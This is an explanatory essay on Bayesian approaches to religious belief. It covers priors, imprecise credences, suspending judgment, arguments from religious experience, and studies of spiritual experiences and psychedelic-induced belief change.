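The Bayes factor could still be far smaller than 10^60. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something other than God, such as a deeper law or a huge number of universes, would have made a life-friendly universe practically certain. Then the probability of fine-tuning without God is at least 1%. If God had a 50% chance of making such a universe, the Bayes factor is at most 50. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate what God would be likely to make. If they are right, even this limit is a guess.

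More specific facts about the universe may further reduce the Bayes factor for theism. Secular Frontier argues that if there is intelligent life at all, naturalism better predicts that it evolved and that most of the universe is hostile to it. Draper adds that a God able to create any intelligent beings would be unlikely to choose ones as flawed as humans. If facts like these are ten times as probable under naturalism as under theism, a factor of 50 falls to 5.

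Fine-tuning may also support a designer without supporting God. Huemer thinks it is a reasonable argument for intelligent design but doubts that a designer would be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. If a reader is 80% confident that there is a designer and thinks there is a 10% chance that a designer would fit that description, her credence in God is only 8%.

The table shows the posterior probability of God's existence for people with different priors if the total evidence favours theism by 50 to 1 or 5 to 1, or counts against it by 5 to 1.

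| Prior | 50 to 1 for theism | 5 to 1 for theism | 5 to 1 against theism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 83% | 17% |
| 10% | 85% | 36% | 2% |
| 1% | 34% | 5% | 0.2% |
| One in a million | 0.005% | 0.0005% | 0.00002% |

The same evidence can make a confident theist of someone who starts out giving God's existence a 50% probability and leave someone who starts at 1% an atheist. In *Guest Post* (2015), the physicist Don Page, a Christian, accepts that this applies to his own argument. He thinks the historical evidence for Jesus's resurrection can make theism very probable for people whose prior is not too low, but that people who initially think theism extremely improbable will discount it.

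Adelstein had a similar dispute about his "anthropic argument" with the hosts of a podcast. He argues that a person is more likely to exist if more people exist, and that a good God would create an enormous number of people. Adelstein says the hosts barely disputed that this raises the probability of God, and mainly objected that theism was too improbable to begin with. He accepts that no single argument should convert someone whose credence in theism is one in 100 trillion, but doesn't think that makes an argument faulty.

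Huemer says that nobody has a good general account of how to choose these priors, but some choices are still better than others. A prior of one in 100 trillion needs a justification as specific as the number, and Draper's five additions at 50% each do not come close to justifying it. A theist who starts at 50% because God either exists or does not has no better justification, since the same reasoning would lead us to expect half of the thousand household objects to be in orbit.

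## Weak evidence, ranges of probability and suspended judgment

Two people can both be 50% confident of a claim for different reasons. One may have studied a lot of evidence and found it evenly matched, while the other has hardly any evidence. Keynes, in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, called the amount of relevant evidence the "weight" of an argument. New evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but it always adds weight. Peden (2018) notes that lawyers use "weight of evidence" differently, to mean which way the evidence points, which we call the balance of the evidence here.

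### Balance and weight

Suppose a woman has watched a coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. She should be about 50% confident that it will land heads next time. She is also 50% confident about a second coin, which a magician has just handed her and which could be biased by any amount in either direction. She then sees each coin land heads ten times in a row. If she began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, her credence in heads after h heads in n tosses should be

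(h + 1) / (n + 2)

For the well-tested coin this is now 511/1,012, or 50.5%. For the magician's coin it is 11/12, or about 92%.

Someone who has never looked into life after death and gives it a probability of 50% is in much the same position as the woman with the magician's coin. Evidence for it with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise her probability to 90%. She is unlikely to learn anything before the next toss of the well-tested coin that would change her estimate for that toss nearly as much.

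Weight does not alter Bayes's rule, however. A scholar who has spent thirty years on the evidence for survival and ended up at 50% would also go to 90% on evidence with a Bayes factor of 9. He is much less likely to come across such evidence, because he has read hundreds of near-death reports and has already allowed for what they have in common. He would learn almost nothing from another. A newcomer might learn a good deal from the same report, so she has more reason than he does to keep reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) draws a similar contrast between evidence that is balanced because it is incomplete, like the newcomer's, and evidence that is balanced because it conflicts, like the scholar's.

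Even when we have little evidence about a claim, it can be clear that we should be about 50% confident in it. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives the example of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Elga contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary. It is similarly hard to say how likely God's existence is, an example Elga also mentions.

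### Why ignorance does not mean 50%

Under the principle of indifference, people who have no reason to favour any possibility over the others should divide their credence equally among them. But the result depends on how they list the possibilities.

| List of possibilities | Credence that there is no god |
|---|---|
| God, or no God | 50% |
| No god, one god, or several gods | 33% |
| The gods of nine religions, or none | 10% |

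An atheist may complain that the last list divides belief into nine parts and counts disbelief only once. But he could just as easily divide disbelief into nine theories of a godless world and count God once, which would put the probability of God at 10%. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates the same problem with an urn of marbles of unknown colours. The next marble has a 1/2 chance of being black if the options are "black" and "not black", but a 1/11 chance if they are the eleven basic colour words of English.

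Defenders of the principle look for a reason to prefer one list of possibilities over another. For a die, the reason to list the six faces is obvious, since they differ only in their markings. Zeus, the Christian God and "no god at all" are not interchangeable in this way. Someone who decides how much credence each deserves is judging priors, as Draper and Swinburne do, and is no longer relying on ignorance alone.

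The philosopher James M. Joyce, whose view Vallinder describes, thinks even finding the right list would not be enough. He argues that with so little evidence, anyone who gives an exact probability claims to know more than they do.

### Credence as a range

Joyce and others therefore allow imprecise credences, which are ranges or sets of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee. Each member has an exact credence and updates it by Bayes's rule, and the person holds a definite opinion only where all the members agree. Suppose a woman's credence in life after death runs from 20% to 60%. If she finds evidence with a Bayes factor of 3, the member at 20% moves to 43% and the member at 60% moves to 82%. Her new range still includes 50%, so she remains undecided about whether life after death is more likely than a fair coin landing heads.

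The main argument for ranges is that the evidence does not support one exact number. Nobody can say what would justify a credence in God of 0.37 rather than 0.38. On this view, a faster brain or a better computer would not help, because the problem does not come from the limits of human psychology.

Ranges also help explain the difference between being indifferent and being undecided, which the philosopher Mark Kaplan has stressed. Suppose a man cannot say whether life after death is more or less likely than heads on a fair coin. If this is because he is exactly 50% confident in life after death, he should think it less likely than heads on a coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time. If he is undecided, he will probably be unable to say which is more likely even with the weighted coin.

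Some evidence for ranges of probability comes from how people bet. The economist Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think blue is more probable. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Both make sense for someone who gives red a probability of exactly 1/3, gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3, and dislikes unknown odds. This evidence is not conclusive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than researchers had thought, and people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage over them.

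### Ranges that never narrow

Someone who wants to assume nothing might start with the widest range possible, every credence between 0 and 1. She could then never learn anything by ordinary updating. Suppose she finds evidence for life after death with a Bayes factor of 1,000. The committee member who started at odds of 1 to 1,000 is now at 50%. But the member who started at one in a billion is only at about one in a million, and others started lower still. In general, if the Bayes factor is K, then for any credence t there is a member who ends up there, namely the one who started at

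p = t / (t + K(1 − t))

Her range therefore still covers everything between 0 and 1. Because she tried to keep a completely open mind, evidence can't change her range, just as no evidence could raise Ben's credence of 0.

Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder shows that it also affects opinions about a coin of unknown bias. If a person's starting range includes every possible opinion about the coin and she then sees 500 heads and 500 tails, her credence in heads on the next toss will still range from 0 to 1.

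Ruling out extreme starting points does not solve this problem. Suppose every committee member starts between 10% and 90%. One of them may start at 80% and be as stubborn as someone who had already seen a million tosses, 800,000 of them heads. After the 500 heads and 500 tails, this member has moved only to 79.97%. Vallinder proves that for every credence in the starting range, some member will end up there, whatever the tosses show.

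Joyce accepts this result for someone who knows nothing about the coin. Vallinder argues that it applies much more widely. If only evidence may rule out an opinion, a person with no evidence must start with nearly all of them. She will then keep a range from 0 to 1 for every claim that her evidence does not logically prove or disprove. She could remove the opinions that evidence barely changes, but she would then be going beyond her evidence. Defenders of ranges make the same objection to people who give exact numbers.

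Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. In the coin case, for example, suppose each member's starting probability of heads has the same weight as exactly two tosses. These probabilities can start anywhere between 0 and 1, but after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses they will all be between 500/1,002 and 502/1,002, or about 49.9% and 50.1%.

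This works because a coin can be tossed repeatedly. Life after death is a single claim, and if the members agree on the Bayes factor, learning about it requires either leaving out those who start very close to 0 or 1 or, as Vallinder mentions, keeping all the members but giving each a weight that rises or falls with the evidence. If the first approach leaves a range of 20% to 60%, evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 moves it to about 96% to 99%. Under both approaches, someone still has to judge which starting opinions to take seriously, though a range makes that judgment less arbitrary than picking one number would.

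### Betting with a range

Elga objects that ranges give poor guidance about what to do. Suppose a laboratory is about to date a relic, and a woman knows she will be offered two bets on the result, Bet A and then, straight afterwards, Bet B. With Bet A, she loses $10 if the relic is from the first century and wins $15 if it is not. With Bet B, she wins $15 if it is and loses $10 if it is not. Taking both guarantees her a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

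If she has an exact credence, she will never refuse both bets. Bet A is worth taking if her credence in a first-century date is below 60%, and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. But if her credence ranges from 10% to 80%, some members of the committee favour each bet and others oppose it. Each bet then seems optional, so she may refuse both and miss out on a guaranteed $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person would have exact credences, although two such people might have different ones.

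Elga considers several responses. The woman could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 45%. But if the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to justify valuing a $100 ticket at exactly $45. Or refusing Bet A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she would then accept Bet B. Elga objects that she would be changing her mind about the relic without learning anything about it, like someone who becomes more confident of rain because he has put on a poncho. She could also plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, Bet B offers her the same gains and losses whatever she did earlier, so the plan gives her no reason to accept it.

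Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not rule out one decision rule. Under this rule, a person works out the lowest expected value of each option across her range of probabilities, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The woman can foresee that if she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because its expected loss at the bottom of her range is $7.50, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees her $5, so she will take both. However, following the rule sometimes means paying to avoid relevant information, which is awkward for anyone still making up their mind about religion.

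Others reject Elga's conclusion altogether. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, adds that the standard theory, which requires exact credences, has serious difficulties of its own with agnosticism. In practice the woman can avoid losing the $5 by noticing that the two bets together guarantee a profit whatever the relic's age. Elga may be right that no simple rule explains why she should act on this once she has refused the first bet, but that seems a weak reason to invent an exact credence about God.

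### Suspending judgment

A person who has never heard of reincarnation has not suspended judgment about it, because she has never considered the question. The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgment is an attitude of its own, and that we cannot define it as having a credence near 50%.

One of her arguments starts from the view that people may suspend judgment about an ordinary claim if they have no evidence for or against it. Suppose a historian has no evidence about ten unrelated details of a lost gospel and gives each a credence of 50%. The historian's credence that all ten are true should be 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, and her credence that at least one is true should be about 99.9%. But she has no more evidence about these combined claims than about the details themselves, so it seems she may suspend judgment about them too. If so, people can suspend judgment with almost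 any credence.

A critic can answer that the arithmetic gives the historian a good reason to disbelieve that all ten are true. This seems right if she knows the details are unrelated, so the argument is not decisive.

Friedman also connects suspending judgment with inquiry. Quanbeck explains in *Kierkegaard on Belief and Credence* that, on Friedman's view, someone who is inquiring into a question has suspended judgment about it. A detective may be 95% confident that the butler is guilty and still not have made up her mind, because she is waiting for the fingerprints. The connection isn't perfect, since people sometimes go back to check that they locked a door when they already believe they did. But the detective example is a good reason to doubt that suspending judgment always means having a credence near 50%. An agnostic who is still looking into whether God exists could likewise have a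 credence of 10% or 90% that God does.

It is harder to say how a Bayesian should represent an agnostic who has no particular credence. The question matters for the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, the view that scientists can accept a theory while remaining agnostic about the unobservable things it describes, such as electrons. He suggested giving the agnostic a range from 0 up to the probability of what the theory implies about observable things, since a theory cannot be more probable than its consequences. For example, if a religion implies that a certain ancient city existed, and an agnostic is 90% sure that it did, her credence in the religion would range from 0 to 90%.

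Alan Hájek objected in 1998 that the bottom of this agnostic's range will stay at 0 whatever she learns. Bradley Monton examined the same problem that year in connection with constructive empiricism. Removing 0 does not help if the range still includes every credence just above it, for the reason given in Vallinder's argument.

An agnostic who wants to be able to learn therefore needs a range that stops well short of 0% and 100%. If her range is 5% to 80%, evidence for God with a Bayes factor of 1,000 would raise it to between about 98% and 99.98%. Because this range extends to both sides of 50%, it also suits someone who accepts Le Poidevin's argument for agnosticism.

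### One per cent for radical doubt

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel assigns probabilities even to possibilities much stranger than God. He defends "1% skepticism", the position of being about 99% confident that the world is roughly as it seems and giving about 1% to all the radical alternatives together. For example, he might be dreaming, living in a computer simulation, or a brain that formed by chance a moment ago and will soon fall apart. He thinks that even a 1% doubt can reasonably affect what people do, and has asked whether he should try to fly in case he is dreaming.

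Schwitzgebel also doubts every serious theory of how the mind fits into the world, including materialism, dualism and idealism (the view that reality is fundamentally mental). He argues that each theory, when worked out in detail, conflicts badly with common sense, and that neither the evidence nor the arguments compel us to accept any of them. If he is right, nobody should be nearly certain that people are wholly physical or that they have immaterial souls, so neither view alone can justify near certainty about whether people survive death.

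Small doubts of this kind limit how confident people can be about other things. A simulation would have a maker, so someone who gives a 0.5% probability to living in one can be at most 99.5% confident that nobody designed the world she sees. This gives little support to the major religions because, as with fine-tuning, a designer need not be God.

One objection is that nothing fixes the number at 1%. Nobody has a track record of telling real worlds from simulated ones, and 0.01% or 5% may seem just as reasonable. Another objection applies only to the possibility of being a brain that formed by chance. We take this possibility seriously because of certain theories in physics, which we accept because of observations. If someone is such a brain, the observations she seems to remember never took place, so she no longer has that reason to take the possibility seriously. The physicist Sean Carroll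 calls theories that undermine themselves in this way "cognitively unstable".

Carroll's point is a good reason to give this possibility less credence than the physics alone might suggest, but it does not apply to dreams, which we know about from ordinary life. Schwitzgebel's 1% is best read as a rough order of magnitude. It rules out a credence of one in a trillion but gives very little basis for choosing between 0.5% and 2%.

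### Committing to a religion while uncertain

People have to decide how to live whether or not they can settle these questions. Someone who is 40% confident that Christianity is true still has to either join a church or stay away. It may seem dishonest for her to recite a creed or call herself a believer.

Quanbeck finds an answer in books that the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard published under the name Johannes Climacus. Climacus appears to contradict himself when he writes that belief excludes doubt, but also that a person with faith must hold on to uncertainty, as if "out on 70,000 fathoms of water". A difference between faith and ordinary belief does not explain this, since Danish has one word, *tro*, for both, and Climacus treats Christian faith as a kind of belief.

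Quanbeck proposes to resolve this by reading Climacus as describing two states of mind. One is what we now call a credence, which should change as new evidence comes in. The other is belief, which Climacus regards as a decision to stop inquiring. After that decision, the believer still admits that she could be wrong, but she leaves that possibility out of her reasoning. When the woman whose credence is 40% considers what it means to love her neighbour, she does not ask whether Christianity is false and the commandment has no authority. If a friend asks how probable she thinks Christianity is, she can still truthfully say 40%.

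On Quanbeck's reading, no amount of evidence forces anyone to close an inquiry, so a historian could be 95% confident that an event in the Gospels took place and still suspend judgment about it for the rest of his life. But a believer with a low credence will find her faith harder to sustain, because she will be more tempted to reopen the question.

This account lets religious people commit fully to their religion while being honest about their evidence. It applies equally to an atheist who is 70% confident that there is no God and has decided to stop debating the matter and live accordingly. Philosophers who hold the threshold view would deny that the woman at 40% believes in Christianity, but they could say that she hopes it is true or acts as if it were. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters if her church asks her to say "I believe" and she wants to be truthful.

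A more serious problem is how long the commitment should last. Quanbeck suggests that for Climacus a person may reconsider an ordinary belief when new evidence appears, but Christian faith requires a commitment never to revise it, even if there is compelling evidence against it. If the woman's credence fell from 40% to 1%, she would go on believing. Her belief would be dogmatic, even though her credence still responded to the evidence. A member of a destructive cult could make the same commitment for the same reason.

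She could instead commit herself the way Climacus allows for ordinary beliefs. She would stop reopening the question every Sunday, but would reconsider if she learned something important, such as that the founder of her church had invented its miracles. Climacus would probably not call this faith, but she would still be able to find out that she was wrong.

How safely she can ignore a 60% chance of error also depends on who would be harmed if she is wrong. If she gives up her Sunday mornings for a religion that turns out to be false, the loss is mostly hers. If her child is ill and her church teaches her to rely on prayer instead of medicine, she should reason from her credence and call a doctor.

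## A religious experience as evidence for the person who has it

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the American psychologist and philosopher William James asked whether mystical experiences give anyone a right to believe what they seem to reveal. As examples of such experiences, Sanderson (2024), in *William James on Mystical Experience*, mentions Christians who sense that Jesus is present, Hindus who feel at one with Brahman, which they regard as the permanent core of reality, and people without a religion who lose themselves in the vastness of the universe. James came to three conclusions:

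1. Well-developed mystical states usually have absolute authority over the people who have them, and have a right to it.
2. Nobody else has a duty to accept uncritically what mystics report.
3. Mystical states show that ordinary consciousness, which relies on the senses and the understanding, is only one kind of consciousness and cannot claim to be the only guide to what we may believe.

James's main reason for the first conclusion was that our ordinary beliefs rest on our senses, and a mystical experience seems as direct to the mystic as any sensation. He added that we could put a mystic in prison or a madhouse without changing his mind, but even if that's true, it doesn't show that the mystic is right. James also gave a reason to doubt that the authority should be absolute. He noted that people with paranoid delusions also hear voices, find new meanings in familiar words and feel that outside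 powers control them. He thought that both kinds of experience come from the same region of the mind, so outsiders must test what comes from it. But a deluded person may feel just as certain as a mystic, so mystics have a reason to test their experiences too. They can treat these experiences as strong evidence without being certain.

James's third conclusion is weaker than it sounds. He thought mystical states might be windows onto a wider world, and that they offer hypotheses we may ignore but cannot refute. This is a good reason to give those hypotheses a credence above 0, but it doesn't determine whether that credence should be 1% or 90%.

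### The principle of credulity

Richard Swinburne makes a stronger claim in *The Existence of God*. His principle of credulity is that if something seems to a person to be present, it probably is, unless there is a special reason for doubt. Sanderson (2025), in *Arguments from Religious Experience*, explains that Swinburne applies this rule to every kind of experience. Someone who seems to see her keys on the table does not need further proof that they are there, and if we trusted our senses only after proving them reliable, we would lose almost everything we think we know. So a person to whom God seems present should believe that God is present, and it is up to critics to show why not. (A companion rule, the principle of testimony, extends this trust to other people's reports.)

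Swinburne allows four kinds of reason for doubt:

1. The person had the experience in conditions that make people unreliable, such as after taking LSD.
2. Similar claims made in similar circumstances have turned out to be false.
3. Other evidence makes it very improbable that the thing was there.
4. Even if it was there, it probably did not cause the experience.

Swinburne thinks most religious experiences pass these tests. Most people who have them have not recently taken drugs and are usually right about what they perceive. God, if he exists, is present everywhere and is among the causes of everything, so Swinburne thinks critics can use the last two reasons only by showing that God probably does not exist. Martin (1986), in *The Principle of Credulity and Religious Experience*, points out that, by Swinburne's own account, his other arguments do not make God's existence very probable without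 this one.

The weak point is the word "probably". A woman who seems to see her friend at a bus stop should believe that he is there. If he died last year, she should suspect that it is someone who looks like him, even if what she sees is exactly the same, because the prior probability that he is there is much lower. An experience with a Bayes factor of K raises a claim above 50% only if the claim's prior was above 1/(1 + K). We hardly ever seem to see a table where there isn't one, so the factor for tables is very large and the prior barely matters. If the factor for a sense of God's presence is 5, the prior has to be above 1/6, or about 17%. Someone who started at 1% can say that Swinburne's third reason for doubt already applies.

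*The appearance of God* (Burns, 2016) rejects both of Swinburne's principles but still concludes that a religious experience is evidence for the person who has it. It relies on phenomenal conservatism, the view that if something seems true to a person, they have some justification for believing it unless there is reason to doubt it. This view is easier to defend than Swinburne's rule, because an experience can be evidence for a claim that remains improbable.

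### Alston's comparison with the senses

The philosopher William Alston defended the whole practice of forming beliefs about God from religious experience, not just single experiences. His argument, which Burns summarises, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without relying on the senses.
2. Nobody can show that religious experience is reliable without relying on religious experience.
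3. Both practices are socially established, coherent, and consistent with what other well-established practices tell us.
4. So the two have basically the same standing, and it is unfair to dismiss one for lacking an independent proof that the other lacks too.

A critic can accept the first step and reply that the senses keep passing tests they could fail. Two strangers who describe the same desk usually agree, and someone who misjudges a stair falls. Sanderson mentions some religious counterparts to these tests. Spiritual guides compare a new experience with scripture and with what earlier believers felt, and prayer or meditation sometimes brings the experience back, although a God with a will of his own need not appear on request.

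Comparing an experience with scripture only shows whether it fits the tradition. Teresa of Ávila, the sixteenth-century Spanish mystic, wrote of a woman who came out of a mystical state convinced that God is present in all things. A "half-learned" man told her that God is present only by grace. She did not believe him, and better-educated men later assured her that she was right, since her conviction matched what the Church taught. Teachers in a different religion might have approved of a different conviction.

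Alston has a good answer to anyone who rejects religious experience only because nobody can prove from outside that it is reliable. But his answer does not show that religious experience is as reliable as eyesight. We have equal reason to trust two untested thermometers, but one may be broken. Several religions also have practices that fit the third step, and where their teachings contradict each other, at most one can be right.

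### When God seems to be absent

Martin proposed a negative version of Swinburne's principle, which says that if something seems to be absent, it probably is. If a person who seems to perceive God should believe in him, then a person to whom God seems absent should disbelieve. Swinburne replied that an apparent absence is evidence only if the person has looked everywhere and would have seen the thing if it were there. Someone who finds no table in a room has usually looked properly, but someone who doesn't find God may not have.

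Sanderson points out that some monks and mystics spend their lives preparing for such an experience and never have one, while some atheists have one without any preparation. Swinburne answers that God may choose not to appear to everyone. This makes the monk's disappointment less surprising, but not irrelevant. Suppose that a monk who prays for decades has a 50% chance of sensing God's presence if God exists and a 10% chance if not, while someone who never prays has a 5% chance if God exists and a 1% chance if not. Both start out 50% confident that God exists.

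| | Credence after sensing a presence | Credence after never sensing one |
|---|---|---|
| Monk who prays for decades | 83% | 36% |
| Person who never prays | 83% | 49% |

Swinburne is right that absence is usually the weaker evidence, and Martin is right that it counts, especially for someone who has looked hard.

Besides failing to find God, an atheist may have had a vivid feeling that the universe is empty and indifferent. The same standard applies to this feeling. If grief or exhaustion would cause it just as often whether or not God exists, it is no evidence against God, however overwhelming it was.

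### Experiences that conflict

Some people report meeting Jesus, Hindu gods or dead ancestors, while others report religious experiences that involve no person. Swinburne thinks that most of them encounter the same reality and describe it in the terms of their own culture. He adds that few people seem to experience anything incompatible with God's existence, such as an all-powerful devil. Sanderson notes that a Buddhist could equally say that "the Christian God" and "Brahman" are names for Nirvana. Burns concludes that because these reports conflict, religious experience does not support the existence of a personal God, but that it still supports the existence of a powerful and good being beyond the material universe.

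James similarly noticed that the mystical feeling of union can combine with almost any philosophy that has room for the mood. A woman who has this feeling can therefore gain confidence in something vague without learning which religion is true. Suppose she gives the Christian God a credence of 20%, an impersonal ultimate reality 20%, and neither 60%. If her experience is five times as likely on each of the first two views as on the third, each rises to about 38%. She is now 77% confident that there is some ultimate reality, but still thinks Christianity more likely false than true. If she had clearly seemed to meet a person who loved her, this might favour the Christian view, unless her upbringing would have led her to interpret the experience that way anyway.

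### Why a natural cause matters only through the Bayes factor

Seeing a table is an event in the brain, and nobody concludes from this that tables are illusions. The same reasoning applies to religious experiences, which sceptics often say are only events in the brain. James argued that even if doctors were right to attribute the ecstasies of saints to hysteria, that would not tell us whether the saints had learned anything true. Swinburne goes further and argues that if God exists, he is responsible for the laws of nature, so an experience of him that comes about through natural processes is still a genuine experience of God.

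An experience can be genuine in this sense without being evidence. A clock stopped at noon is right at noon, but nobody can learn the time from it because it always reads noon. A religious experience is evidence for God only to the extent that people would have it more often if God exists than if he does not.

Suppose that in a given situation natural causes would give a share n of people a sense of God's presence whether or not God exists, and that God, if he exists, would give it to a further share g. Then

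Bayes factor = (n + g) / n

If n is 1% and g is 4%, the factor is 5. If psychologists then discover that natural causes produce the experience in 4% of people, the factor falls to 2. If the figure is 40%, the factor falls to 1.1. On these assumptions the factor never drops below 1, so finding a natural cause can make the experience nearly worthless as evidence for God but can't turn it into evidence against him.

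Suppose Ruth is washing up one evening, rested and sober, when she has a vivid sense that someone loving is in the room. She is 20% confident that God exists, and judges that this experience is 5 times as likely if he does as if he doesn't. Her odds go from 1:4 to 5:4, so her credence rises to about 56%. Her brother Daniel, also at 20%, has an experience that could feel exactly like hers, but he has taken a drug that causes such experiences in 60% of people whether or not God exists. His Bayes factor is 0.6/0.6, or 1, so he should stay at 20%.

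| Credence before | After a factor of 5 | After a factor of 2 | After a factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 56% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Finding the factor is the hard part, because nobody can do an experiment to find out how often God would produce such experiences. Psychologists can help estimate how often natural causes produce them, at least by finding out who has them and when.

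### Who senses gods and spirits

The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and her colleagues made the largest comparison across cultures, reported in *Sensing the presence of gods and spirits across cultures and faiths* (Luhrmann, Weisman and colleagues, 2021). They carried out four studies in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, with 2,384 participants in total. In the first, trained fieldworkers interviewed 334 committed religious believers in depth. The second used shorter interviews with 766 adults from the general population and 260 charismatic evangelical Christians. In the third and fourth, 519 and 505 students filled in questionnaires. *Rates of Spiritual Presence Events* (Schille-Hudson, Weisman and Luhrmann, 2024) gives a total of 3,150 because the 766 adults were apparently counted twice.

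Schille-Hudson and colleagues compared how many people said they had ever had each of 18 experiences. Overwhelming emotion in prayer was the most common, at 66% overall, and out-of-body experiences were the least common, at 15%. The rates for some of the others varied a great deal between countries.

| Experience | US | Ghana | Thailand | China | Vanuatu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| God or a spirit put a thought in their mind | 54% | 79% | 37% | 35% | 84% |
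| God or a spirit sent a dream | 48% | 81% | 60% | 29% | 64% |
| Smelled God or a spirit | 10% | 20% | 29% | 7% | 21% |
| Tasted God or a spirit | 18% | 52% | 5% | 1% | 39% |
| A spirit took control of their body | 10% | 29% | 11% | 10% | 30% |

These figures do not represent whole countries. The samples in Ghana and Vanuatu included more charismatic Christians, and most of the Chinese participants in the later studies were atheists. Still, the common experiences are mostly ordinary ones, such as a thought or a dream, that the person attributes to a god or spirit. Everyone has thoughts that seem to come from nowhere, so on its own such a thought has a Bayes factor close to 1. The rarer experiences tend to follow local interests. Thai has an unusually rich vocabulary for smells, and more people in Thailand reported smelling a spirit. In Ghana, where traditional priests and priestesses let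 the gods speak through them, 31 of the 40 whom the fieldworkers interviewed said a spirit had possessed them.

Luhrmann and colleagues found that two things predicted who had spiritual experiences in all their studies. One is "porosity", the belief that thoughts and feelings can pass directly between a mind and the world. To measure it, the researchers asked questions such as whether one man's anger could make his neighbour ill. The other is "absorption", a tendency to lose oneself in music, nature or imagined scenes. The direction of cause is less clear, since someone who has felt a spirit enter her mind has a good reason to think that minds are porous.

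Reynolds (2021), in *These two factors are linked to the experience of otherworldly phenomena*, reports that in the last study, porosity and absorption also predicted mistakes with no religious content, such as hearing a telephone that had not rung. This is probably the most important finding for a sceptic, because it suggests that some people are prone to perceive things that are not there, and that this accounts for some of their religious experiences too. A believer can reply that the same sensitivity may produce more real perceptions as well as more false ones. Both explanations could be true, but the finding should still raise anyone's estimate of n, and a person who often hears phones that aren't ringing should raise it further for herself.

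The findings do not mean that people who hear God are ill. *The Shaman and Schizophrenia, Revisited* argues that the voices charismatic Christians and others hear seem different from those in psychosis. It also reports that the Christians who pray more hear them more often. Many practise for years, imagining God's arm around them and scanning their thoughts for words from him. *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* distinguishes presences that people seek, through prayer, ritual or drugs, from those that come uninvited. Other things being equal, an uninvited presence like Ruth's is better evidence than one that was sought, because no training explains it.

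Repeated experiences add less evidence than they seem to. Two independent experiences, each with a factor of 5, would have a combined factor of 25. But Schille-Hudson and colleagues favour a "kindling" theory, in which one such experience makes similar ones easier to have. If this happens whether or not God exists, the tenth time Ruth senses a presence adds little to the evidence from the first.

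### What people believe after psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs let researchers study powerful experiences whose immediate cause is known. The most striking figures on belief change come from surveys that ask people to look back. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes* reports that the share who called themselves believers (in God or an ultimate reality, for example) rose from 29% before a psychedelic experience to 59% after it. *Navigating groundlessness* (2025) cites a survey by Davis and colleagues in which half of the atheists who had taken DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, said they were no longer atheists. In *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (2022), Nayak and Griffiths surveyed 1,606 people and found that the share who thought insects are conscious rose from 33%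 to 57%.

Nayak and Griffiths recruited only people who said that a trip had changed their beliefs, so their survey can't measure how often that happens. The same caution applies to *Learning from boundlessness* (2026), in which 65 of about 90 users reported a shift in their worldview or their spiritual or religious beliefs. People may also misremember what they used to believe.

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, avoided the memory problem by questioning people before and after a psychedelic ceremony. They measured how strongly people agreed that, for example, there is another realm beyond the physical world. Of the 866 participants, only 122 were included in the comparisons over time. Their scores moved away from physicalism by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. For the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic,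 the shifts were 0.53 and 0.73. These changes are small to fairly large, but there was no comparison group, and the people who kept answering may have been those most affected by the ceremony.

Timmermann and colleagues also had data from a randomised trial in which 30 patients with depression received psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, and 29 took the antidepressant escitalopram. The psilocybin group shifted by 0.45 standard deviations, and the escitalopram group showed no significant change. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.041) on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08.

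Other results conflict with these. Researchers followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory and found little or no change in their metaphysical beliefs, although they did attribute minds to more things, including plants and rocks. PsyPost's *Psychedelics linked to religious disaffiliation but not spiritual change* describes a large study in which psychedelic users were less likely than others to believe in God or in life after death. Users of other illicit drugs showed the same pattern, so the drugs themselves may not be the cause. Together, the studies are good evidence that psychedelics change some people's beliefs, but not that they usually make people religious.

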